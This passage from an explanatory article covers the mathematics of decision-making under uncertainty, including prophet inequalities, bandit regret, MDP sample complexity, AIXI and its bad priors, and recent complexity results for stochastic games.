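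With one taxi, this is the house seller's problem again. With more, the dispatcher has to track which ones are free, and 100 taxis allow about $10^{30}$ combinations of free and busy taxis. Backward induction still works in principle, but it may take time exponential in the number of taxis.

Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that, for some constant below 1, earning that fraction of the philosopher's average is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. A fast algorithm for doing so is therefore unlikely to exist. In *Online Matching*, Huang, Tang and Wajc (2024) describe the constant as "some 0.999 ratio".

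The proof turns a logic game into a taxi problem. In the game, the player sets one variable to true or false, a coin flip sets the next, and so on. The player tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible on average. Each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Even approximating the best average was already known to be PSPACE-hard.

Each variable gets two taxis, labelled "true" and "false". For a variable that the player sets, a passenger who is certain to appear can take either taxi, and the one left free shows the value chosen. For a variable that the coin sets, a passenger appears half the time and can take only the "true" taxi. The variable is false if he appears and true if he doesn't. Finally, each condition gets one very rare, very profitable passenger, who can take only the taxis that match the parts of that condition. If the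 condition is satisfied, one of those taxis is free. The dispatcher's average profit therefore rises with the average number of satisfied conditions, so an efficient dispatcher who came close enough to the philosopher would also solve the logic game.

Later results showed that simpler problems are also hard. Braverman and colleagues proved hardness even when every match is worth the same. Teng and Yang proved that getting within some constant factor of the philosopher is NP-hard even when all requests are drawn independently from one distribution. They also considered the house seller's problem with buyers arriving in random order, where computing an exactly optimal policy is at least as hard as the counting problems in #P, although an efficient algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired.

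### How close efficient algorithms come

Papadimitriou and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that earns at least 51% of the philosopher's average. This only slightly improved on the 50% already available, but it showed that an algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the philosopher's average than anyone can guarantee of the prophet's.

Their method uses a limit that applies to the philosopher but not to the prophet. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the probability that a policy gives taxi $i$ to passenger $t$, who appears with probability $p_t$. A dispatcher without foresight makes all earlier assignments independently of whether passenger $t$ will appear, so

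$$x_{i,t} \leq p_t\Big(1 - \sum_{s<t} x_{i,s}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that taxi $i$ is still free. A prophet can exceed this limit by keeping the taxi free exactly when the passenger is coming.

In the house seller's worst case, if she accepts the sure offer with probability $x_1$ and the large one with probability $x_2$, her average is $x_1 + x_2/\varepsilon$. Under the limit, $x_2 \leq \varepsilon(1-x_1)$, so her average is at most 1, which is what the optimal policy earns. Without the limit, she could choose $x_1 = 1-\varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$ and get the prophet's average of $2-\varepsilon$.

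With many taxis, a computer can quickly find the probabilities that maximize profit under these limits, and that profit is at least as high as the philosopher's. Usually no real policy achieves all of those probabilities at once, so the algorithm uses them as a guide. When a passenger appears, it picks a taxi at random according to the probabilities and, if that taxi is free, assigns it with a suitable probability. If this fails, it may try a second taxi, which raises the guarantee above one half.

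Better ways of coordinating the random picks raised the ratio to 65.2% and then, in work by Braverman and colleagues, to 67.8%. In November 2026, Teng and Yang still listed this as the best ratio for the general problem. Nobody knows how close to 99.9% an efficient algorithm could get.

### Is the prophet a fair standard?

An obvious objection to using the prophet as a benchmark is that nobody can see future draws. In the house seller's worst case, a perfect decision-maker scores barely more than 50% against the prophet, and so does someone who always refuses the first offer. The low score suggests a serious fault, even though no one without foresight could do better. *Philosopher and Prophet Inequalities for Divisible Items* (Oliveira, Singh and Singla, 2026) treats the philosopher as often the more suitable benchmark, because it measures what an algorithm loses by being computationally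 efficient and excludes the unavoidable loss from not seeing the future.

The reply is that the prophet is useful for measuring that unavoidable loss. For any algorithm on any particular problem,

$$\text{prophet} - \text{algorithm} = (\text{prophet} - \text{philosopher}) + (\text{philosopher} - \text{algorithm}).$$

The first difference on the right is the value of perfect information, which more computation can't reduce. The second is the largest possible gain from better computation. A comparison with only the prophet combines the two differences, while one with only the philosopher leaves out what a forecast might be worth.

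The prophet's average is also easier to calculate than the philosopher's. In the taxi problem, a computer can estimate the prophet's average by simulating the passengers many times and finding the best assignment for each simulated day in hindsight, which takes polynomial time. The philosopher's average may be too hard to compute, so people can use the prophet's as a ceiling on it.

The table compares guarantees for several problems, using the ratios that Teng and Yang list.

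| Problem | Philosopher's share of prophet | Efficient algorithm's share of prophet | Efficient algorithm's share of philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, known order | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| One item, identical distributions | 74.5% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Matching, known order, different profits | 50% | 50% | 67.8% |
| Matching, identical distributions, equal profits | 82.1% | 71.6% | at least 71.6% |

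The third row supports the objection. Efficient algorithms already guarantee half of the prophet's average, and even the philosopher can't guarantee more. But coming close to the philosopher's average is PSPACE-hard. Comparing algorithms with the prophet doesn't reveal this difficulty because the worst case for that comparison is the house seller's problem, where the computation is trivial.

The two standards are useful together in the last row. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) proved in *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching* that when many requests arrive from a known distribution and each match counts the same, the best possible guarantee against the prophet is $1 - e/e^e$, or about 82.1%. In the worst case, then, missing information alone lowers the average result to about 18% below the prophet's. Their policy doesn't run in polynomial time, and the best known efficient algorithm guarantees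 71.6%. A better efficient algorithm might close that gap of about 10 percentage points, but none could guarantee more than 82.1%.

These percentages describe worst cases, and the worst case for information need not be the worst case for computation. They also change when a fixed amount is added to every payoff. If the house seller and the prophet each received an extra $100 whatever happened, her share in the example with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ would rise from 50% to 99%, while the prophet's lead would still be 99 cents. For a particular decision, the difference in dollars therefore shows how much a forecast is worth better than the ratio does.

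## What if the odds themselves are unknown?

The house seller knew the distribution of every offer, and the programs that solved Yahtzee were given the probability of each die face, one sixth. A player who doesn't know the odds has to learn them from experience. A faster computer analyzes that experience sooner, but it can't extract more information than the observations contain.

### Two slot machines

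Suppose that two slot machines each pay $1 on a win. One wins 50% of the time and the other 51%, and the player doesn't know which is which. After $n$ plays of each, the gap between the two observed win rates averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the gap when

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} = 0.01, \qquad n \approx 19{,}200,$$

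or roughly 20,000 plays of each machine. At that point the better machine is ahead 97.5% of the time. After only 1,000 plays of each, the worse machine is level or ahead about one time in three.

If the plays are independent and the odds never change, only the total wins and losses on each machine help identify the better one, not their order. Choosing the machine with more wins already makes the best use of those totals. A player who watches the totals and stops once one machine has a clear lead can reach the same reliability with about 9,000 plays of each on average. This too takes only simple arithmetic, and no computer can reduce the number to a few hundred.

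### The price of learning

The player has to experiment to find the better machine, but each play of the worse one costs a cent on average. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, with $K$ machines, or arms, and $T$ plays in total. The player's regret is the payoff lost, on average, compared with playing the best machine from the start.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that some of this loss is unavoidable. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains, a good strategy must, for large $T$, play each inferior machine at least about

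$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(p, p^*)}$$

times. Here $p$ is the inferior machine's chance of winning and $p^*$ the best machine's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence one play gives on average that the machine isn't paying at the rate $p^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,p^*) = p\ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}.$$

For 50% and 51% it is only 0.0002. In the long run, each tenfold increase in $T$ therefore requires about 11,500 more plays of the worse machine, at a cost of about $115.

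A strategy is "good" here if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every set of machines. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) calls such strategies uniformly efficient. The theorem would be false without this condition, because a player who always uses the left-hand machine has no regret when that machine is the best.

The proof considers a player who gives up on a machine after $n$ plays. If that machine actually paid slightly more than 51%, equally discouraging results would still occur with probability of roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The player would then have abandoned the best machine and would lose winnings proportional to $T$. To keep the average loss from this mistake small, its probability must be reduced to about $1/T$, which requires $n \times \mathrm{KL}$ to be at least $\ln T$.

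Lai and Robbins also found a rule that reaches their bound. Each machine gets an optimistic estimate of its payout, called an upper confidence bound, and the player chooses the machine with the highest one. The estimate is more generous for machines the player has rarely tried, so the player still returns to them now and then.

A second bound covers the worst case. For any algorithm, there are machines on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives an example with $K$ machines, where one wins more often than the others by about $\sqrt{K/T}$ and the others win half the time. If the player spreads $T$ plays evenly, each machine gets $T/K$ tries, which is barely enough to detect a difference of that size. The player therefore plays the other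 machines for much of the game and loses around $T \times \sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$.

*Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives explicit constants for payoffs that follow a bell curve. If ten machines can have average payoffs anywhere within 50 cents of zero, and the standard deviation is $1 per play, every algorithm loses at least about $395 over a million plays on some set of such machines. That is only about 0.04 cents per play, and the loss per play shrinks as the game gets longer.

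MOSS, an algorithm that does a few arithmetic operations per machine, already has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, as *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) notes. More computation can reduce this regret by a constant factor at most.

Extra information can help much more. If the player knows the best machine's average payoff and a minimum gap between it and the others, some strategy keeps total regret below a fixed limit forever, according to *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013). For example, a player who knows that the better machine wins 51% of the time can recognize it without endlessly rechecking the other one. Knowing only the size of the gap is not enough to keep regret below a fixed limit.

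### Learning a whole MDP

In an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, the learner has something like a slot machine for every pair of state and action. Suppose a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state as often as it likes. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the value of every action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding lower bound for finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

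$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

$S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, so there are $SA$ state-action pairs to sample. The $\varepsilon^2$ arises for the same reason as with the slot machines, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many plays. The remaining factor depends on how far ahead the learner must look. With discount factor $\gamma$, rewards matter for about $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Errors in the estimated probabilities build up over those steps, and after $n$ samples of each pair the error in a policy's value is about $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

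In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10. Getting within 0.1 of the optimum takes on the order of a billion samples. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same 0.1 margin, it takes on the order of a trillion.

Processing the samples is comparatively cheap. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, found an algorithm whose running time and number of samples both have nearly this same bound. The computer does little more work than it takes to read the data. (This is relative to the number of states, which can itself be astronomical when the problem has a compact description.)

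These are worst-case bounds, and some problems need less data. In some MDPs, the starting state hardly matters after a few steps. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this number of steps can then replace one of the three factors of $H$. If $H$ is 100 and the starting state hardly matters after 5 steps, the learner needs roughly a twentieth of the data.

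More computation can produce more data when the odds are already known. A program given the rules of Yahtzee, for example, can simulate as many practice games as computing time allows. But a simulator only reproduces the odds put into it, so someone has to play an unfamiliar slot machine to learn its odds.

### Prediction with unlimited computation

A learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible explanation of the data at once. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in 1964. Imagine feeding random bits, chosen by fair coin tosses, to a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. The chance of producing a particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. Solomonoff's prior, $M(x)$, is the probability that the computer's output starts with the string $x$:

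$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ on computer $U$. After seeing $x$, the predictor assigns probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next digit being 1. If the data so far are 0101010101, short programs that keep alternating have most of the weight, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to 0 than to 1.

This method learns quickly if the data come from a source whose probabilities some program can calculate. Let $\mu$ be that source, and let $K(\mu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the predicted and true probabilities that digit $t$ is a 1, then

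$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(M_t-\mu_t)^2\Big] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the theorem. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 347 over an endless sequence. The predicted probability can therefore be off by more than 10 percentage points on fewer than 35,000 occasions on average. If the source involves no chance at all, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a limit of about $K(\mu)$ wrong guesses, or 1,000 in this example.

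When the source is a fair coin, the predictions converge to 50% and the predictor is wrong half the time, like everyone else. When the coin is slightly biased, even this predictor has to wait for data. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives an upper limit on the number of bets that such a predictor needs to start winning:

$$\Big(\frac{2\,\Delta}{\bar p}\Big)^2 \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

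Here $\Delta$ is the range of possible profits per bet, $\bar p$ is the average profit per bet of someone who knows the odds, and $w$ is the predictor's initial weight on the truth. Suppose a coin favors one side 51% to 49% and bets pay even money. An informed player gains 2 cents per dollar on average. A predictor that starts with weight ½ on each direction of bias needs at most about 28,000 bets. With an initial weight of $2^{-100}$ on the truth, the limit rises to 2.8 million.

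No computer can calculate $M$, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually output $x$. This is also why Legg's construction of a sequence that defeats any given program doesn't apply to $M$. A computer can run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that match, but nobody can tell how much the total still has to rise. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that this makes the method unusable for making predictions or building an AI. Defenders of the method, including Solomonoff, have argued that it can still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that approximate it.

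### The AIXI equation

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His imaginary agent, AIXI, has unlimited computation and doesn't know what environment it is in. At each step it takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

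The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. The last sum includes the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, together with one imagined future. Each has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from now until the end.
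- The alternating sums and maxima are Bellman's backward induction, with observations and rewards in place of states.
- The "arg" at the front means that the answer is the best action itself, not its value.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI doesn't earn the most in every individual environment, and an agent built for slot machines could easily beat it at slot machines. This is the same kind of guarantee as in the die game, except that the environment the agent is in is also a matter of chance.

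AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's prior. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for AIXI's original form, which has no fixed lifetime, no program can even produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one. One difficulty is that no program can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Such a program becomes possible if we accept any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best and also change how value is defined, but its user would never know whether the current answer was final.

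*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to length $l$ that take at most time $t$ per step. Its running time grows in proportion to $t \times 2^l$. Even if programs are limited to 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, $2^l$ is about $10^{90}$.

### When the prior is bad

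AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, in effect the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For prediction, switching languages adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar limit holds for AIXI.

The main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. The prior gives a weight of ½ to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. It gives a weight of $\varepsilon/2$ to the ordinary mixture of environments. While the agent follows the policy, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. With these weights and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects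 less than $\varepsilon$ from deviating. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$ that way.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, such an agent could forever play a slot machine that wins 10% of the time, even though the one next to it wins 51%. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that correctly predicts only every third digit of a sequence. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would get a third of the digits right, whereas guessing by coin toss would get half. The agent already calculates correctly, so more computation would not help.

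The dogmatic language isn't very strange by the usual measure, the number of extra bits needed to translate between it and an ordinary language. This weakens the objection that nobody would choose it. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating the other way mainly requires a description of the foolish policy, which may be short. Leike and Hutter also report that an attempt to define a "natural" universal computer failed.

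AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always does nothing. Any two different policies act differently in some situation. There is an environment in which the first policy's action in that situation gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and any other action gives 0 at every step. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

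AIXI still maximizes the average under its own prior, so these results are consistent with the guarantee that Genewein and colleagues describe. But they show that the guarantee is only as good as the prior. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of prior may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train an approximate predictor on as much data as possible from the sources of interest.

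### Exploring forever

A bad prior can last because the agent never tests it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. Action A always pays ½. Action B pays 1 from some unknown time onward and 0 before that, or, with probability ½, never pays at all. The agent discounts by 0.9 per step and initially gives a probability of ¼ to B paying from the start. Trying B once at the beginning is worth

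$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 from always choosing A. But suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will ever pay is now 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent sensibly gives up, and if B starts paying at step 200 it will never find out.

One response is to require asymptotic optimality, meaning that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, whatever the environment. Thompson sampling is a simple method that achieves a version of this. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's average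 shortfall goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives some weight. A dogmatic prior can delay this but not prevent it, because the agent occasionally draws an environment in which disobedience brings more reward.

The guarantee puts no limit on how long the agent takes to approach optimal behavior, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible for such a broad class of environments. Past losses also don't count against the agent. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. To prove that regret per step goes to zero, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

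Cohen and colleagues showed that traps are a serious problem for an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Assuming the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1. Incapacitated means that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself. The agent can never permanently rule out an untried course of action, because it might lead to the maximum reward forever. So it keeps trying everything, including things that might destroy it. If each such attempt has at least a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is below 1 in 20,000, and it approaches zero as attempts continue.

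Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less often. This is a weaker guarantee than optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor not doing anything disastrous.

More recent work has broadened the theory without removing these limitations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends it to environments that contain other agents of the same kind. AIXI cannot represent such agents because they aren't computable. The paper again recommends added exploration to correct for bad priors. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly instead of modeling the environment. AIQI eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behavior if its prior gives some weight to the truth.

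### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems appear to rule out general-purpose learning. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes a version in which a learner sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every algorithm has the same average error rate on the unseen items, which is 50% with two possible labels and 90% with ten.

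The proof is short for binary sequences. Suppose a learner has seen ten digits and all $2^{11}$ sequences of eleven digits are equally likely. Whatever the first ten were, exactly one sequence continues with 0 and one with 1, so any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Making all sequences equally likely is the same as tossing a fair coin for each digit, so in this setting the theorem means that nobody can predict a fair coin better than chance.

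The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about the world, and that no amount of computation can replace it. Some learners can still be better than others in practice, because real problems don't look like uniform draws. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself, so a uniform draw almost always produces data without any pattern worth finding. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed, and that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data that have simple structure. For the two slot machines, assuming that each has fixed odds already departs from the uniform distribution, and that assumption makes 20,000 plays informative about the next one.

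## How hard is it to compute the best policy exactly?

When the odds are known, as in Yahtzee, finding an optimal policy is purely a matter of calculation. How hard the calculation is depends on how the problem is written down, whether there is an opponent, and how much of the state is visible. Some versions are routine to solve, while for others no algorithm exists.

### When every state is listed

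The easiest case is an MDP given as a complete list of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. If the number of steps is no greater than the length of the list, backward induction solves it in polynomial time. If the process never ends and rewards are discounted, backward induction has no last step to start from, but the problem can be rewritten as a set of inequalities.

Suppose a workshop has one machine. Each day the owner can run it hard, which earns 10 but breaks it half the time, or gently, which earns 7 and breaks it one time in ten. Repairing a broken machine costs 4 and takes a day. The discount factor is 0.9 per day. If $W$ and $B$ are the most that the owner can expect from a working and a broken machine, then

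$$\begin{aligned} W &\geq 10 + 0.9\,(0.5W + 0.5B),\\ W &\geq 7 + 0.9\,(0.9W + 0.1B),\\ B &\geq -4 + 0.9W. \end{aligned}$$

Each line requires a situation's value to be at least the value of taking one action and acting optimally afterwards. The true values satisfy all three lines, and any other numbers that do are at least as large, because no policy can earn more than those numbers. The true values are therefore the solution with the smallest sum $W + B$. They are about 60.92 and 50.83. At those values the two sides of the second line are equal, so the owner should run the machine gently. With a discount factor of 0.5, running it hard would be better.

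Minimizing a sum subject to inequalities like these is called linear programming. In general there is one unknown per state and one inequality per pair of state and action, so 1,000 states with 10 actions each give 1,000 unknowns and 10,000 inequalities. Ye (2023) credits de Ghellinck, D'Epenoux and Manne with writing MDPs this way in 1960. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so MDPs can be too.

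Khachiyan's method encloses the solution in ever smaller ellipsoids until only one candidate is left. When the numbers in the problem have more digits, candidates can lie closer together, so the method needs more rounds. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers both slow each operation and increase the number of operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, longer numbers don't increase the number of arithmetic operations, which depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities.

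OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on November 24, 2026. For an MDP, the algorithm needs at most a fixed power of the number of states and actions in operations, no matter how many digits the probabilities have or how close the discount factor is to 1. The problem was already in P, so the result doesn't move MDPs into an easier class.

Most practitioners use policy iteration instead. It starts with any policy, calculates its value in each state, switches to actions that look better, and repeats. If the workshop owner started with the policy of always running the machine hard, $W$ would be 56.55. One gentle day followed by hard running would be worth 57.03, so the owner would switch. Ye describes the method as remarkably successful in practice. But *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*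 (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a lower bound for its best-known form that is exponential in the number of states when the discount factor is part of the input. The new algorithm therefore gives a guarantee that policy iteration lacks.

On the same day, OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short walk along the edges of a many-sided shape always exists between any two corners. The simplex method solves a linear program by walking from corner to corner of such a shape. The result isn't bad news for policy iteration, because short walks always exist in the linear program of an MDP. Each corner corresponds to a policy, and each edge changes the action in one state, so with 1,000 states, a walk of at most 1,000 edges connects any two policies. The difficulty is in finding that walk. Huiberts also doubts that the refutation matters much for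 other linear programs. Simplex software doesn't follow the textbook walk, and an AI system she consulted put the smallest counterexample in dimension $10^{10^{19}}$.

### Adding an opponent

Now suppose two players with opposite goals move a counter around a listed set of positions, and chance moves it from some of those positions. In 1992 the computer scientist Anne Condon studied the simplest version, in which Max tries to reach a target and Min tries to prevent it. The question is whether Max can win with at least a given probability.

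Here is a small example. At position A, Max can take a gamble that wins 60% of the time, or toss a coin, winning on heads and moving the counter to B on tails. At B, Min can send the counter back to A or impose a gamble that Max wins 30% of the time. The winning chances $a$ and $b$ from the two positions satisfy

$$a = \max\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 b,\; 0.6\big), \qquad b = \min(a,\; 0.3).$$

The solution is $a = 0.65$ and $b = 0.3$. Max should toss the coin, and Min should impose the gamble.

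Condon proved that the general problem is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no". The proof uses the fact that each player has an optimal policy that fixes one move per position. In the example, the policy "toss the coin" is enough evidence that Max can win at least 60% of the time. Once Max's policy is fixed, Min faces an ordinary MDP, and linear programming finds Min's best reply. Similarly, Min's policy is enough evidence that Max can't win 70% of the time, and a computer can check it by calculating Max's best reply.

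If a problem in both NP and coNP were NP-complete, the two classes would be equal, which most theorists doubt. Condon's result therefore suggested that a fast algorithm might exist, but nobody found one for more than thirty years.

### How 2026 settled the question

The two equations above define a rule that turns one pair of estimates into another. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it gives $(0.6, 0)$, then $(0.6, 0.3)$, then $(0.65, 0.3)$, which it leaves unchanged. The value of such a game is always a fixed point of this kind. The rule is also nonexpansive, meaning that changing every input by at most some amount changes every output by at most the same amount.

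Applying the rule repeatedly can be very slow. If each round reduces the error by only one part in $2^{50}$, a number with about 50 binary digits, the method may need around $10^{15}$ rounds to make a noticeable improvement. The progress of 2026 came from faster ways to find fixed points. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points (2026)* credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for Condon's games, known as simple stochastic games. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt n}$, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

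In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) went further, giving an algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time. This means that the exponent in the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, $n$. For an input of a million symbols, $n^3$ is $10^{18}$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{120}$, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is about $10^{301}$, and $2^n$ has more than 300,000 digits.

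The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per unknown. Each round, it moves one face in every dimension inward by an eighth of the cube's width. The fixed point can't be close to both of two opposite faces, so at least one of each pair is safe to move. After 104 rounds, the cube is less than a millionth of its original width. The hard part is labeling which faces are safe to move. The algorithm splits the unknowns into two halves and solves smaller problems recursively, which gives labels that are reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. It then combines many of these labels by weighted voting to get reliable ones.

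At about the same time, OpenAI released a separate quasipolynomial algorithm for games in which players compete over the long-run average payoff. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's method exploits the structure of games, while theirs works for any nonexpansive rule. They also note that a polynomial-time method for finding approximate fixed points would settle the complexity of Condon's games.

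Researchers found such a method within weeks. Kalai (2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information among the main results of late November in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) supply the missing step in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. They adapt a search procedure from OpenAI's linear programming paper and prove that the adapted version finds an approximate fixed point of any nonexpansive rule in time polynomial in the number of unknowns and the number of digits of accuracy.

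That is enough to solve Condon's games exactly. We first give the game a tiny chance of ending at each step, so that there is only one fixed point. A polynomial number of digits then determines the exact answer. With $n$ fair-coin positions, for example, each winning chance is a fraction with a denominator of at most $4^n$. Two different such fractions are at least $1/16^n$ apart, so an approximation accurate to a little over $4n$ binary digits identifies the right one. Simple stochastic games are therefore in P, and the quasipolynomial bounds from October are no longer the best known.

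The main theorem of Lu and colleagues instead limits the number of arithmetic operations to $N^{O(2^k)}$, where $N$ measures the size of the game and $k$ is the number of random positions. For any fixed $k$, this bound is strongly polynomial, so it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or the number of digits in the probabilities. The general polynomial-time result works for any number of random positions, but its running time does depend on those digits.

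The algorithm removes the random positions one at a time. In the example, suppose we replace the coin at A with a prize of unknown value $x$. Min will still impose the 30% gamble at B, so the coin is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.3 = 0.65$, and $x$ must be 0.65. In larger games, the algorithm runs the solver for one fewer random position, leaving $x$ as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities that involve $x$, a separate run at a test value settles the comparison. A run with $T$ steps may trigger up to $T$ further runs of $T$ steps each. Removing one random position this way roughly squares the running time, so the exponent doubles with each position and grows by a factor of 1,024 after ten.

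If there are no random positions, the bound is an ordinary polynomial. This answers a question that *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial (2026)* listed as open in October. That paper showed that one of the most promising methods for discounted games without chance is not strongly polynomial.

Neither guarantee is much use in practice so far. A problem can be in P and still take a long time to solve. With the constants that Lu and colleagues use in their proof, the fixed-point search would make more than $10^{40}$ queries for a problem with just two unknowns, while simple repetition solved the example, which also has two unknowns, in three rounds. The constants make the proof easy and are probably far from the best possible.

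### Rules instead of lists

Few large problems come with a list of states. Christos Papadimitriou analyzed problems with compact descriptions in *Games Against Nature* (1985). One example is the logic game from the taxi problem, in which a player and a coin take turns setting variables to true or false. Suppose the player wins if "y or not z" and "z or not y" both hold, which requires y and z to match. If the coin sets y first, the player can always win by setting z to match. If the player must go first, the chance of winning is 50%. With 100 variables, the game can go about $10^{30}$ different ways.

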